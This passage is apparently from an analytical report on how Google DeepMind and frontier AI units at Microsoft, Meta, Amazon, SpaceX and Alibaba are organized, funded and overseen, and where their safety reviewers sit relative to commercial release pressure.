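The dates of Google's reorganizations are public, so an outsider can try to compare the company's conduct before and after each one, which the anonymous interviews do not allow. Over 12 years, Google moved DeepMind, its main AI lab, closer to the rest of the company. It moved safety staff separately, first toward the lab and later partly away from it.

### A lab that wanted more independence

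In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company founded in 2010. DeepMind kept its own chief executive, co-founder Demis Hassabis, but lost a years-long bid for more independence, according to The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

A looser legal tie could have given DeepMind stronger decision rights, such as the power to refuse a customer, but the lab would still have needed someone to pay for its chips and salaries. Cruise ran largely independently of GM, but its independence helped little once GM stopped funding its robotaxis.

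Some of DeepMind's autonomy seems to have come from Hassabis himself. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites an earlier Reuters investigation into his resistance to some projects that could have earned new revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent company, or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. If Hassabis was protecting the lab, that protection could end when he left, regardless of the lab's place in the organization chart.

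### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI lab, the Brain team, inside its research division. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's leaders feared it could hurt the search business. In April 2023, they combined Brain and DeepMind into one unit, Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, moved out of management, according to two people quoted by Fortune (2023).

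In Google's announcement of the merger, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the new unit would help build "more capable systems more safely and responsibly" and "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis combined the same two aims in his note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023). A year later, Pichai listed what the company's restructuring had achieved, and the benefit he named for this merger was faster progress on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

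Having one lab instead of two could have helped or hurt safety. With two labs, a product team that failed to get a risky model from one could have tried the other. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, this arrangement lets through the largest number of dangerous projects. But two labs can criticize each other's work, and researchers who dislike one lab's standards can move to the other without leaving the company.

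### Who pays for the lab

In the same months, Alphabet changed how it accounted for DeepMind. Until the end of 2022, it reported the lab's results under Other Bets, its group of ventures outside Google's main business, such as the self-driving company Waymo. On an earnings call in February 2023, Pichai described the aim for these ventures as "creating good businesses" (Alphabet (2023)). From the first quarter of 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind's costs as unallocated corporate costs, which belong to no business unit. In *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023), Alphabet attributed the change to DeepMind's increasing work with Google's consumer and cloud businesses and with the other ventures. It reported the merged lab's costs the same way from the second quarter.

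Alphabet later renamed this line "Alphabet-level activities". The line's losses have grown quickly, but they do not measure the lab's costs because the line also includes finance staff, philanthropy and some legal fines.

| Operating profit or loss, in billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services (search, advertising, YouTube, devices) | 95.9 | 121.3 | 139.4 |
| Google Cloud | 1.7 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
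| Other Bets | −4.1 | −4.4 | −7.5 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −9.2 | −10.5 | −16.8 |

According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, Google Services, which mostly sells advertising, earned far more than the company's other businesses. In practice, then, advertising pays for most of the lab's work.

Alphabet used to account for DeepMind as a venture that might one day support itself. It now accounts for DeepMind as a shared supplier, whose value lies in what the other businesses can do with its models. DeepMind therefore has no profit target of its own, which removes one source of pressure, but it faces another from internal customers who all want their features soon.

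That pressure can become excessive if the customers pay nothing. Suppose a product team at Larkfield wants a special version of a model that would earn $3 million but cost the lab $5 million in work. The team would drop the idea if it had to pay for the work, but if the work is free it will ask, and Larkfield loses $2 million whenever the lab agrees. The lab also has a longer queue of launches and less time to check each one.

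Alphabet's published accounts do not show whether Google works this way, because they are written for investors and managers may use other rules to charge one another internally. In the same 2023 update, Alphabet said it would divide the cost of some other shared research, such as tools for its programmers, according to how much each business benefited, but it chose to keep the cost of AI research at the corporate level.

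The company also records certain fines and settlements at the corporate level instead of charging them to business units, so a penalty for a harmful model might not reduce the reported profit of the unit that pressed for its release. As in the earlier budget example, a unit that bears little of a loss may spend too little on preventing it. Losing customers would still hurt the business units directly.

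A frontier lab needs chips as much as money. Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units, but does not have enough to meet demand. Its cloud division sells access to them, and the lab trains models on them. A source told Cai that the two had been in conflict over how to divide the supply.

### A consumer product joins the lab

Pichai wanted to concentrate computing power and give the product divisions a single place to go for models, so in April 2024 he moved Google Research's model-building teams into Google DeepMind, making it the divisions' only supplier.

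In October 2024, the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, joined Google DeepMind, as Google's *The AI opportunity* announced. By August 2026, the app had more than 950 million monthly users. The move let researchers see directly how people use their models, so they could learn sooner about problems that appear only in use. It also gave the lab's managers a monthly user count to track. Facebook's integrity staff had found it hard to argue against such metrics, because evidence of harm arrives late or not at all.

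In June 2025, Google made the lab's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect as well. *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that he answered directly to Pichai in the new job. He still reported to Hassabis as chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He therefore had two bosses, as in a matrix organization, and Pichai was also Hassabis's boss.

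Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, to put Gemini into products across the company. Four of Cai's sources said some DeepMind leaders then lost influence over Gemini while he became its central figure. Five sources said he had already overseen model development for more than a year when Google announced the next change.

### The change at the top in August 2026

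On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. A Google spokesperson said that he would have the final say on major decisions for the lab.

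In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to meet Google's need to "accelerate all this work", in Pichai's words, while freeing Hassabis to give his full attention to shaping the future of artificial general intelligence. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time for the big picture and would keep advising the lab's leaders. He added that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, and had been for a while.

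In May, Google promised to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but it had still not done so by August. Nolan (2026) counted three missed deadlines in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Three engineers blamed the delays on too little priority for AI that writes code. One of the lab's engineers had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said constant crunch time was burning people out.

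Two people told Cai that Google had held the model back because it lagged behind rivals in internal tests. This shows that Google can delay an important launch for months, despite some damage to its reputation. A safety unit might not be able to get the same delay, because the reason here was weak performance, especially in coding, and everyone involved wanted a stronger model.

Pressure also came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who holds no executive title. In April 2026 he urged hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster. According to one of Cai's sources, Brin used his standing as a founder to push resources toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention. An outsider who looked only at reporting lines, budgets, metrics and decision rights would miss his influence.

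Three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that losing a chief executive without getting a new one meant losing some independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this. A spokesperson said that the lab would keep its own leadership and its research autonomy, that power was not shifting to California, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain in London.

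Kavukcuoglu had already reported to Pichai for over a year in his other job, so in that respect the formal change was modest. But the lab no longer has a separate chief executive between its operating head and Pichai. Kavukcuoglu now decides the lab's major questions and also answers for the delivery of Gemini, and he built a reputation elsewhere in Google for attention to commercial needs. Senior cloud managers expected his appointment to ease the conflict over chips. A cloud division usually welcomes a decision on chips because it expects to get more of them or a more predictable supply.

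Dean left the same day to start a company with three colleagues. Google told Axios that the two announcements were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Dean told *The New York Times* that outside a public company, his team would be freer to make choices that did not serve purely financial interests (reported in Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Some staff under the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to that research.

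Nolan and Cai relied on anonymous sources, four in one case and seven in the other, from a lab with many more employees, and unhappy people are more likely to call a reporter. But the public record supports their reporting on the deadlines, and Google acknowledged that it had to improve at coding.

Belonging to a rich company does not seem to have relieved the pressure on the lab to keep up. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without the best model. But Google researchers' accounts suggest that competition for prestige and staff can push a lab almost as hard as the need for revenue.

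### Responsible-AI teams in 2024

Google divided its safety staff between two parts of the company. In April 2024, Google Research's responsible-AI teams joined Google DeepMind, where they were closer to the people building the models. Pichai had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, a central group closer to Google's products, where the company was spending more on testing AI.

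Pichai said this created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". That may be true if each group knew which risks it was responsible for. FMSB's warning about financial firms applies here too, because a risk that begins in a model and causes harm in a product could be one that neither group takes responsibility for.

The changes came shortly after a public embarrassment in which Google paused Gemini's ability to create pictures of people because it had produced historically inaccurate images, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. In the memo announcing the transfers, Pichai also said that Google was standardizing launch requirements for AI features and testing more for vulnerabilities. If Gemini made fewer such mistakes later in 2024, the new tests would explain the improvement at least as well as the new reporting lines.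 A second scandal of that size was also unlikely to follow the first, even without these changes.

### The transfer to global affairs

On August 6, 2026, Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis told staff that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind for Google's corporate reporting structure. In late August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move about 90 people from the lab's AI responsibility team into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES dated the transfer to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganization.

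Some of this team's work is hard to call nontechnical. Its members tested whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studied how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. A weapons test requires people who understand both the science and the model, because they have to find the prompts that draw out dangerous knowledge and judge whether the answers would help someone make a weapon.

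Staff told their managers they were worried about independence and access, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*. Blueprint for Free Speech reported that some asked to join research groups that were staying in the lab, and that Google refused. A request to change jobs is stronger evidence of concern than a complaint on a message board, because the person making it has something to lose. But staff may also have wanted to stay because a research lab offers better colleagues and a better career than a policy division.

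Google said that many of its teams work on AI safety and that its responsibility teams would have more influence if they were closer together. In 2024 it had wanted such teams to be closer to the people building its AI. Both aims are reasonable, but moving a team closer to one group usually means moving it farther from another.

The best argument for the transfer, which Google did not make in its statement, is that global affairs has no model to launch. Testers inside the lab would have answered, through their managers, to Kavukcuoglu, who has to deliver Gemini. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost, and a policy division meets that standard better than the lab does.

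However, Google's global affairs staff have their own reasons to prefer good news, because they have to persuade governments that the company can be trusted with powerful models. A test showing that Gemini could help a terrorist would make their work harder. Facebook's policy department had a similar conflict over content rules. Research on the psychological effects of chatbots is just as sensitive. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described a lawsuit by parents in North Carolina who blame Google's AI for a child's suicide.

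The arrangement that creates this conflict also makes policy staff less likely to mislead officials by accident, because they work beside the testers. Cruise's head of government affairs, by contrast, went into meetings with regulators without knowing what the engineers knew. Policy staff also have a long-term interest in not being caught misleading officials. How serious the conflict is depends largely on whether the head of global affairs can edit a test report or delay sending it to the lab and to Pichai.

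The team would keep using DeepMind's computing power, and the safety teams that work on model behavior, privacy and security stayed in the lab, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. The article is an unsigned summary and so a weaker source than the others. Google therefore kept safety research in DeepMind but separated the people who test for certain dangerous uses, and for effects on users, from those who study and change how the model behaves.

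That separation can slow down safety fixes even if nobody interferes with the results. If a tester finds that a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, someone in the lab has to change the training or add a filter, and the tester has to check that the change worked. When the two work in the same division, they can repeat this several times a week. When they work in different divisions, each round may need a formal request, and there may be time for only one or two before a launch. Google could prevent this by giving the transferred team a written right to early access and named contacts in the Gemini teams, but it has not said publicly whether the team has either.

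On paper, the transfer changed the team's reporting line but not its computing power. Google has not disclosed how it will judge the team's work or whether the team can delay a release, and those two parts of placement could easily matter more.

### Speaking up after September

The main dispute at the lab since then has been about what employees may say. In early November 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that many DeepMind contracts forbid staff to criticize Google, even after they leave. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which recounts the *Post*'s report. One employee told the *Post* that speaking out was often the only way the public learned about harms and potential harms.

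Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. According to The A.V. Club, Google had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. An employee who doubts that the clause is enforceable still has to decide whether to risk breaking it.

The clause makes the September transfer harder to judge. The people who know whether the testers still see models early are the transferred staff and the Gemini developers, and many of them may have signed it. If none of them complains in public, that could mean the arrangement works or that they are afraid to speak. Ali and colleagues met the same difficulty when nondisclosure agreements kept ethics staff from giving interviews.

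Employees have had little success in changing Google's decisions by other means. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers at the lab, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on the lab's safety team, campaigned internally for months and tried to enlist Dean, then resigned in June. Other London staff had started a union drive in May. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Google's leaders decided on the contract, and working inside the lab, however close to the models, gave safety researchers no say in it.

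### Can any change in safety be matched to a move?

No public evidence links a change in Google's safety conduct to any of these reorganizations. Google (2026) says that experts review its AI launches before release, but its description is too general to show whether the reviews became stricter or looser when the reviewers changed departments.

The timing of Google's safety reports can't isolate the effect of moving its AI teams, because the company changed several things at once. Timing is easy to measure, and publishing test results with a model is better than publishing them weeks later, but other changes could also affect it. In April 2024, Google moved model builders and safety staff together while setting new launch requirements after a scandal. In August and September 2026, it replaced the lab's leader, removed the chief executive's post and transferred the testers, all while a flagship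 model was late. Theories based on leadership and theories based on structure both predict a change after that, so earlier or later reports would not show which explanation is right.

Even a single clean move would be hard to assess from so few models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap between a model's release and its safety report varies with a standard deviation of 20 days, and that a reorganization lengthens the gap by 10 days on average. The number of models a researcher would need on each side of the move is

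n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10²,

or about 63. At four major models a year, that takes almost 16 years on each side. A change of 30 days would need only seven models on each side, or about 21 months before and 21 months after. Since the 2023 merger, Google has left the lab's structure alone for that long only once, between October 2024 and August 2026, and it gave Kavukcuoglu his second job in the middle of that period.

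Google's internal records would be much more informative than its publication dates. For each model, Google presumably knows when the weapons testers first got access, how many versions they tested, what changes they requested and whether the developers made them. The September transfer moved one group of testers while others stayed in the lab, so an auditor could compare the two groups before and after. If only the transferred testers began to get models later, a new leader or a late flagship would be a poor explanation, because both groups worked under the same deadlines. The comparison would also include models under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, for which losing a few days of testing could matter most.

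## Frontier model units at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and Alibaba

Google trains its Gemini models and runs its Gemini chatbot in the same lab. Microsoft gives these jobs to separate groups. Meta keeps model researchers and product teams in one organization, and Amazon has joined its model builders to the engineers who design its chips. These choices affect how much managers stand to lose by delaying a model.

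The table shows the latest confirmed position at each company in 2026. "Not disclosed" means the company has declined to give the figure. "Not confirmed" marks a point without firm evidence, though the company may have published the information.

| Company | Frontier unit and its leader | Leader reports to | Who pays for computing power | What the unit should deliver | Where safety staff sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
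| Microsoft | Superintelligence team, Ali Farhadi | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | Microsoft; the team's share is not disclosed | Frontier models that make Microsoft self-sufficient | A central Office of Responsible AI, and "champions" inside product groups |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs, Alexandr Wang | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Meta; who divides it up is not confirmed | Superintelligence, and AI products for billions of people | Recent security hires are in the Labs; others not confirmed |
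| Amazon | Frontier Model Research, Pieter Abbeel | Peter DeSantis, who reports to the chief executive | Amazon; who divides it up is not confirmed | Fast, cheap models for coding and business agents | Not confirmed |
| SpaceX | The former xAI; day-to-day leader not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Grok models; targets not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Alibaba | Qwen team; current leader not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Qwen models; targets not confirmed | Not confirmed |

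### Microsoft separates its models from Copilot

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI used to bar Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence itself and cap the size of the models it could train, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run a consumer AI unit that included Copilot, the company's AI assistant. In November 2025, once Microsoft was free of these limits, he set up a team inside Microsoft AI to work toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

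Suleyman led the team at first. By August 2026 Farhadi was in charge and described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency, as Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5*.

In March 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella gave Copilot its own leader by promoting Jacob Andreou, who merged its consumer and business teams. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) described a group under heavy commercial pressure. Only about 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paid for Copilot features, and investors were worried about the company's spending on data centers. Andreou's staff had built one new tool in about two months, a speed that impressed Nadella. By June the group had 11,000 people, according to *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026).

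The division of responsibilities on the product side is still changing. In October, Microsoft assigned one more executive to Andreou and two to Charles Lamanna, whose job also covers Copilot, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*.

Separating the two groups could make it cheaper to delay a model. Microsoft's applications can use other companies' models as well as its own, and the company still works closely with OpenAI, so Copilot does not have to wait for Farhadi's team. Suppose the office software at Larkfield, the invented company, would earn an extra $10 million a week with a better model. If only Larkfield's own lab can supply that model, four more weeks of safety tests cost $40 million in lost earnings. If an outside model would bring in $8 million a week in the meantime, Larkfield loses only $2 million a week, or $8 million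 in total. If the tests are meant to prevent a $1 billion accident, they are worth running when they reduce the risk by at least 4 percentage points without the outside model, or 0.8 points with it.

This benefit depends on what Microsoft expects of the team. If its mission is to make Microsoft self-sufficient, every Copilot feature that runs on an OpenAI model shows that it has not yet succeeded, and its managers may hurry anyway.

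There are two other drawbacks. If one lab refuses a request, a product group that can choose between suppliers could ask another, as Google's product teams could before its two labs merged. The people who see Copilot fail in use also work for a different executive from the people who can retrain the model. Google avoided the second problem by moving its chatbot into the lab.

### Microsoft's central review

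A company can close the first of those gaps by reviewing the finished product, whichever model it contains, as Microsoft does. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules, applies to models, developer platforms and finished applications. The Office of Responsible AI created the Standard, and Natasha Crampton is the company's chief responsible AI officer.

Microsoft has described the office's reporting line in two ways. *Responsible AI*, a Microsoft article about its internal projects, says the office "reports into" the board of directors. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says only that its responsible-AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board through a committee on environmental, social and public policy. The difference matters because directors who hire an officer and set the office's budget have much more control than directors who hear its briefings.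 Neither description identifies who decides Crampton's pay.

Senior executives oversee the program through a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly. Its leaders are Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. The other members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales. These vice presidents can make their own divisions follow the rules, which a separate office might struggle to do. But many of them also have products to launch, so a rule that slowed several divisions at once could get little support from the council.

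Below the council, each division has an executive and a lead for responsible AI, and the teams within it have champions who review impact assessments. The champions work alongside the people building the products and share their interest in launching them. The central office and its specialists provide a second review. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten per working day. It also handled more than 450 cases in a stricter program for sensitive uses, such as systems that affect someone's access to health care.

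At that rate, most reviews cannot be very thorough. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, about one for every 25 reviews. That may be sensible if most reviews concern small features and the red team chooses the dangerous ones. The choice depends partly on the product teams. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software then assigns the applicable requirements, much as in Meta's automated review. The company says it has added quality checks to the process.

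Small teams need the central office most. Arshad (2026) reports in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* that Nadella has made the 11 developers behind Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, a template for the rest of the company. A team that small can work quickly, but it is unlikely to include anyone whose main job is safety.

The reviews also cover Microsoft's own models. For the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, the model developers identified explicit violence, nudity and risks to children as the main dangers, and the company then added safeguards to the models, the platform and Bing Image Creator. The developers know the models best, but if they missed a danger at this first step, someone else would have to notice it later.

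In September 2026 Suleyman also unveiled a code of conduct that sets out a chain of command and constraints for Microsoft's models, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief*. The executive responsible for delivering the models is therefore also a leading voice on how they should behave, which gives the rules weight with the people who train the models. But if a rule made a model less useful, the executive who had promoted the rule would also be under pressure to relax it.

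### A research lab changes bosses

A recent case at Microsoft also shows how a new reporting line can change what a team works on. In November 2026, the researcher John Langford described a clash after Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a lab in Microsoft Research, to Microsoft AI. He said the lab's new leaders favored making models larger over pursuing new research ideas, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Langford and several of the lab's founding researchers left.

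*Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research* (O’Shei, 2026) summarized Langford's post and said that Microsoft had dissolved AI Frontiers, a lab of about 50 people. But Microsoft Research said the lab would continue its work under the new structure.

Langford gives one side of the dispute, which was not about safety, but the same thing could happen to safety researchers who join a model-building unit. Their new managers would value a filter ready by the next release more than a study that might produce useful results in three years. The researchers would gain access to the newest models but could lose control over what they study.

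### Meta puts security staff in two places

Meta announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. In January 2026, The Information listed the unit's leaders as Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software company GitHub. Wang is also Meta's chief AI officer and reports to Zuckerberg.

In August 2025, Meta divided the Labs into groups for research, products and infrastructure. Wang kept the group that trains the largest models, and Friedman took charge of products. FAIR, the company's older research lab, continued under Rob Fergus.

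The unit has Zuckerberg's personal backing and ample funding. Meta plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years on its pursuit of superintelligence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", Witman reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026).

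Reporting directly to the chief executive can increase the pressure on a frontier unit as well as its independence. At Meta, no sales division can set Wang a deadline for a model, but Zuckerberg can, and he has staked far more on the result than any sales manager could.

In June 2026, Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a company that made tools for testing and guarding AI systems, along with other staff. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Bo Li and Dawn Song went to work under Friedman, and Sanmi Koyejo under Fergus at FAIR.

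If Friedman still ran the product group, Li and Song saw early what Meta was about to launch, but they reported to the person responsible for launching it. Koyejo is further from launches and probably has less influence on them. Perrow advised against scattering specialists in this way. The rest of the Virtue AI team could make up for the scattering, depending on where Meta put them.

In the arrangement Axios described, none of the three reports to a separate head of safety. It is not confirmed how the new hires work with Meta's risk organization, which is outside the Labs.

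Meta has kept changing its management structure too. In January, nearly 30 people reported directly to Wang. Meeting each of them for half an hour would take almost 15 hours a week. Bad news travels faster in a flat structure because it passes through fewer managers. But with so many people to supervise, Wang may in practice leave most decisions to them, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for an overloaded boss.

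Meta seems to have found that a flat management structure has limits in at least one division. After a year of telling managers to write code, it asked some engineers to lead teams again, Tronco (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. The division was Applied AI, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026).

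### Amazon puts models beside chips

In December 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Peter DeSantis in charge of a new organization for the company's most ambitious AI models, its chips and its quantum computing. DeSantis had been at Amazon for more than 27 years and had helped build its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. In a memo that Amazon published, Jassy cited the advantages of improving models, chips and cloud software together.

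Amazon's model builders came from a division that also supplied the AI behind the Alexa voice assistant, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). Abbeel, a robotics researcher, took over the team that builds the base model.

DeSantis admitted in June 2026 that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year, as Stan (2026) reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. A month later, Amazon stopped developing most of its Nova models and moved resources to Abbeel's team. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the team's new model was due at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and business agents, on December 1, during the conference (Amazon, 2026).

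A company can quietly postpone an ordinary launch, but a launch planned for a conference is much harder to postpone because thousands of customers have already booked flights. If testers find a serious fault in the last week, managers have to choose between releasing the model anyway and explaining its absence on stage. They can guard against this by finishing the safety tests a month early or by having something else to announce.

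The timing matters more for Ergo than for most models because Amazon published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, invited customers to modify the model. If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can fix a fault for everyone or switch the model off, but Amazon cannot recall downloaded copies of Ergo.

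In the announcement, Amazon also draws customers' attention to speed, cost and scores on coding tests. On one test made from Amazon's own business tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, the best of the open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. If Amazon judges Abbeel's staff on the same results, the multitask model predicts that they will give less attention to safety work that no score measures. How Amazon sets their pay is not confirmed.

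Putting models and chips under one executive adds another goal, which is to promote the chips through the models. Amazon trained Ergo partly on Trainium, its own AI chip, so the model's success helps market the hardware. The two teams can also learn from each other. Amazon designs its chips around real workloads, including its own (Amazon, 2026), and a team training large models under the same executive is a useful source of them.

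It is less clear who decides how many chips the model builders get. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026. DeSantis oversees chip design, but AWS, under Matt Garman, rents the chips to customers, and the model builders need them for training. Google had to settle the same conflict between its lab and its cloud division. If customers come first at Amazon, safety tests may have to compete for the remaining chips, as they did at Larkfield.

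Amazon can reduce that pressure because it has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, which lets AWS make money from AI even when Amazon's own models fall behind. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone". If Amazon's head office can accept second place, it can also accept a late release. But Abbeel's team took over the resources of the discontinued models, and could lose them in turn if it fails.

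The placement of Amazon's safety staff within the company is unconfirmed. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes tests of Nova Premier that included outside specialists. Nemesys Insights checked whether the model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and METR checked whether it could automate AI research. The report also names the company's AGI SF Lab in San Francisco as one of two channels for advanced safety research. Within nine months, Amazon had made Nova Premier a low priority and closed its AGI Lab, apparently the same lab.

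Amazon had founded the lab mainly to build useful agents, so its closure may not have been a large loss for safety. But it shows that when safety research is done inside a unit with another purpose, the research can end because the company gives up on that purpose, without anyone deciding that the research was unnecessary.

### SpaceX and Alibaba

In February 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. Musk already led both companies, so the top of the reporting line stayed the same. But if a Grok model caused a scandal, SpaceX could now lose satellite customers or government launch contracts. As in the budget example, this risk would make the AI staff more careful only if SpaceX made them bear part of the loss.

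SpaceX's safety practices for rockets have not been confirmed to reach its AI staff, and they seem unlikely to spread without deliberate effort. Much of the discipline in spaceflight comes from outside the company. The FAA licenses commercial launches and NASA reviews spacecraft before they carry its astronauts, but neither agency has comparable authority over the release of a chatbot. Boeing's experience suggests that safety practices can also fail to spread between parts of a company, since its reforms for engineers did not prevent a failure on the factory floor.

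The practice most worth copying would be the review before a rocket launch, in which people outside the project can see the test results and object. To find out whether SpaceX does this for Grok, an outsider would need to know who attends the equivalent meeting before a model is released and whether any of them work outside the AI unit.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud company, develops the Qwen models and publishes the weights of many of them. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, left in March 2026 during a reorganization of the team, and other members also left. The new reporting lines and the position of any safety staff are unconfirmed.

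Departures like these can weaken safety work under any new structure. The people who trained a model know which data they filtered and which odd results they did and didn't investigate. They write little of this down, and after they leave, reviewers can't ask them about it. NASA had the same problem when few of Boeing's experienced engineers followed their work from California to Houston.

### Where revenue, training and safety meet

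The chief executive of any company is responsible for revenue, model training and safety review. These companies differ in how many levels below the chief executive, if any, a single manager is also responsible for all three.

Meta comes closest to having one manager for all three. The Labs include the people who train the models, people who turn them into products, and the security specialists from Virtue AI. But Meta's advertising revenue belongs to other parts of the company, and the separate risk organization may still review what the Labs release.

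At Amazon, two of the three are partly combined under DeSantis, who is responsible for the models and a growing chip business. Garman runs the cloud division that sells both to customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether DeSantis also oversees the safety reviewers who check Ergo.

Below Nadella, Microsoft assigns Copilot customers to Andreou and Lamanna, models to Suleyman, and central review to Crampton's office. These responsibilities are not fully separate, because product teams assess their own work first and the council includes executives who build and sell AI. The evidence does not show whether SpaceX and Alibaba separate these responsibilities.

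The earlier theories favor Microsoft's central office for its more independent judgment and Meta's new hires for their earlier access. Which advantage matters more depends on the kind of fault. A reviewer can catch a dangerous answer in the final week before release, but a flaw in the training data may be too expensive to fix by then.

Microsoft's arrangement may also look stronger simply because the company has published more about it. Microsoft has issued a long report on its reviews, while Meta's structure is known mainly from leaked charts and memos. The table could therefore omit a capable safety team or list an office that product managers have learned to bypass.

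A fairer comparison would need the kind of internal records that would help an auditor at Google, but from every company, along with the number of chips the testers had. If, for example, Microsoft's reviewers typically got a model two weeks before release and Meta's specialists had it for three months, Microsoft's reviewers might gain little from having a separate boss.

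## Who can stop a model release

Reviewers gain little from early access and a separate boss if nobody can hold back a release. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, now part of SpaceX, have each published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will look for and respond to severe dangers in its most capable models. The frameworks mostly cover tests and safeguards, but a few paragraphs on governance cover who approves a release, on whose advice, and whether anyone outside the frontier unit can refuse.

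Such frameworks began as voluntary promises. Microsoft traces its framework to commitments that it and 15 other AI companies made in May 2024. The European Union and two American states have since given them some legal force.

### Microsoft's route to a decision

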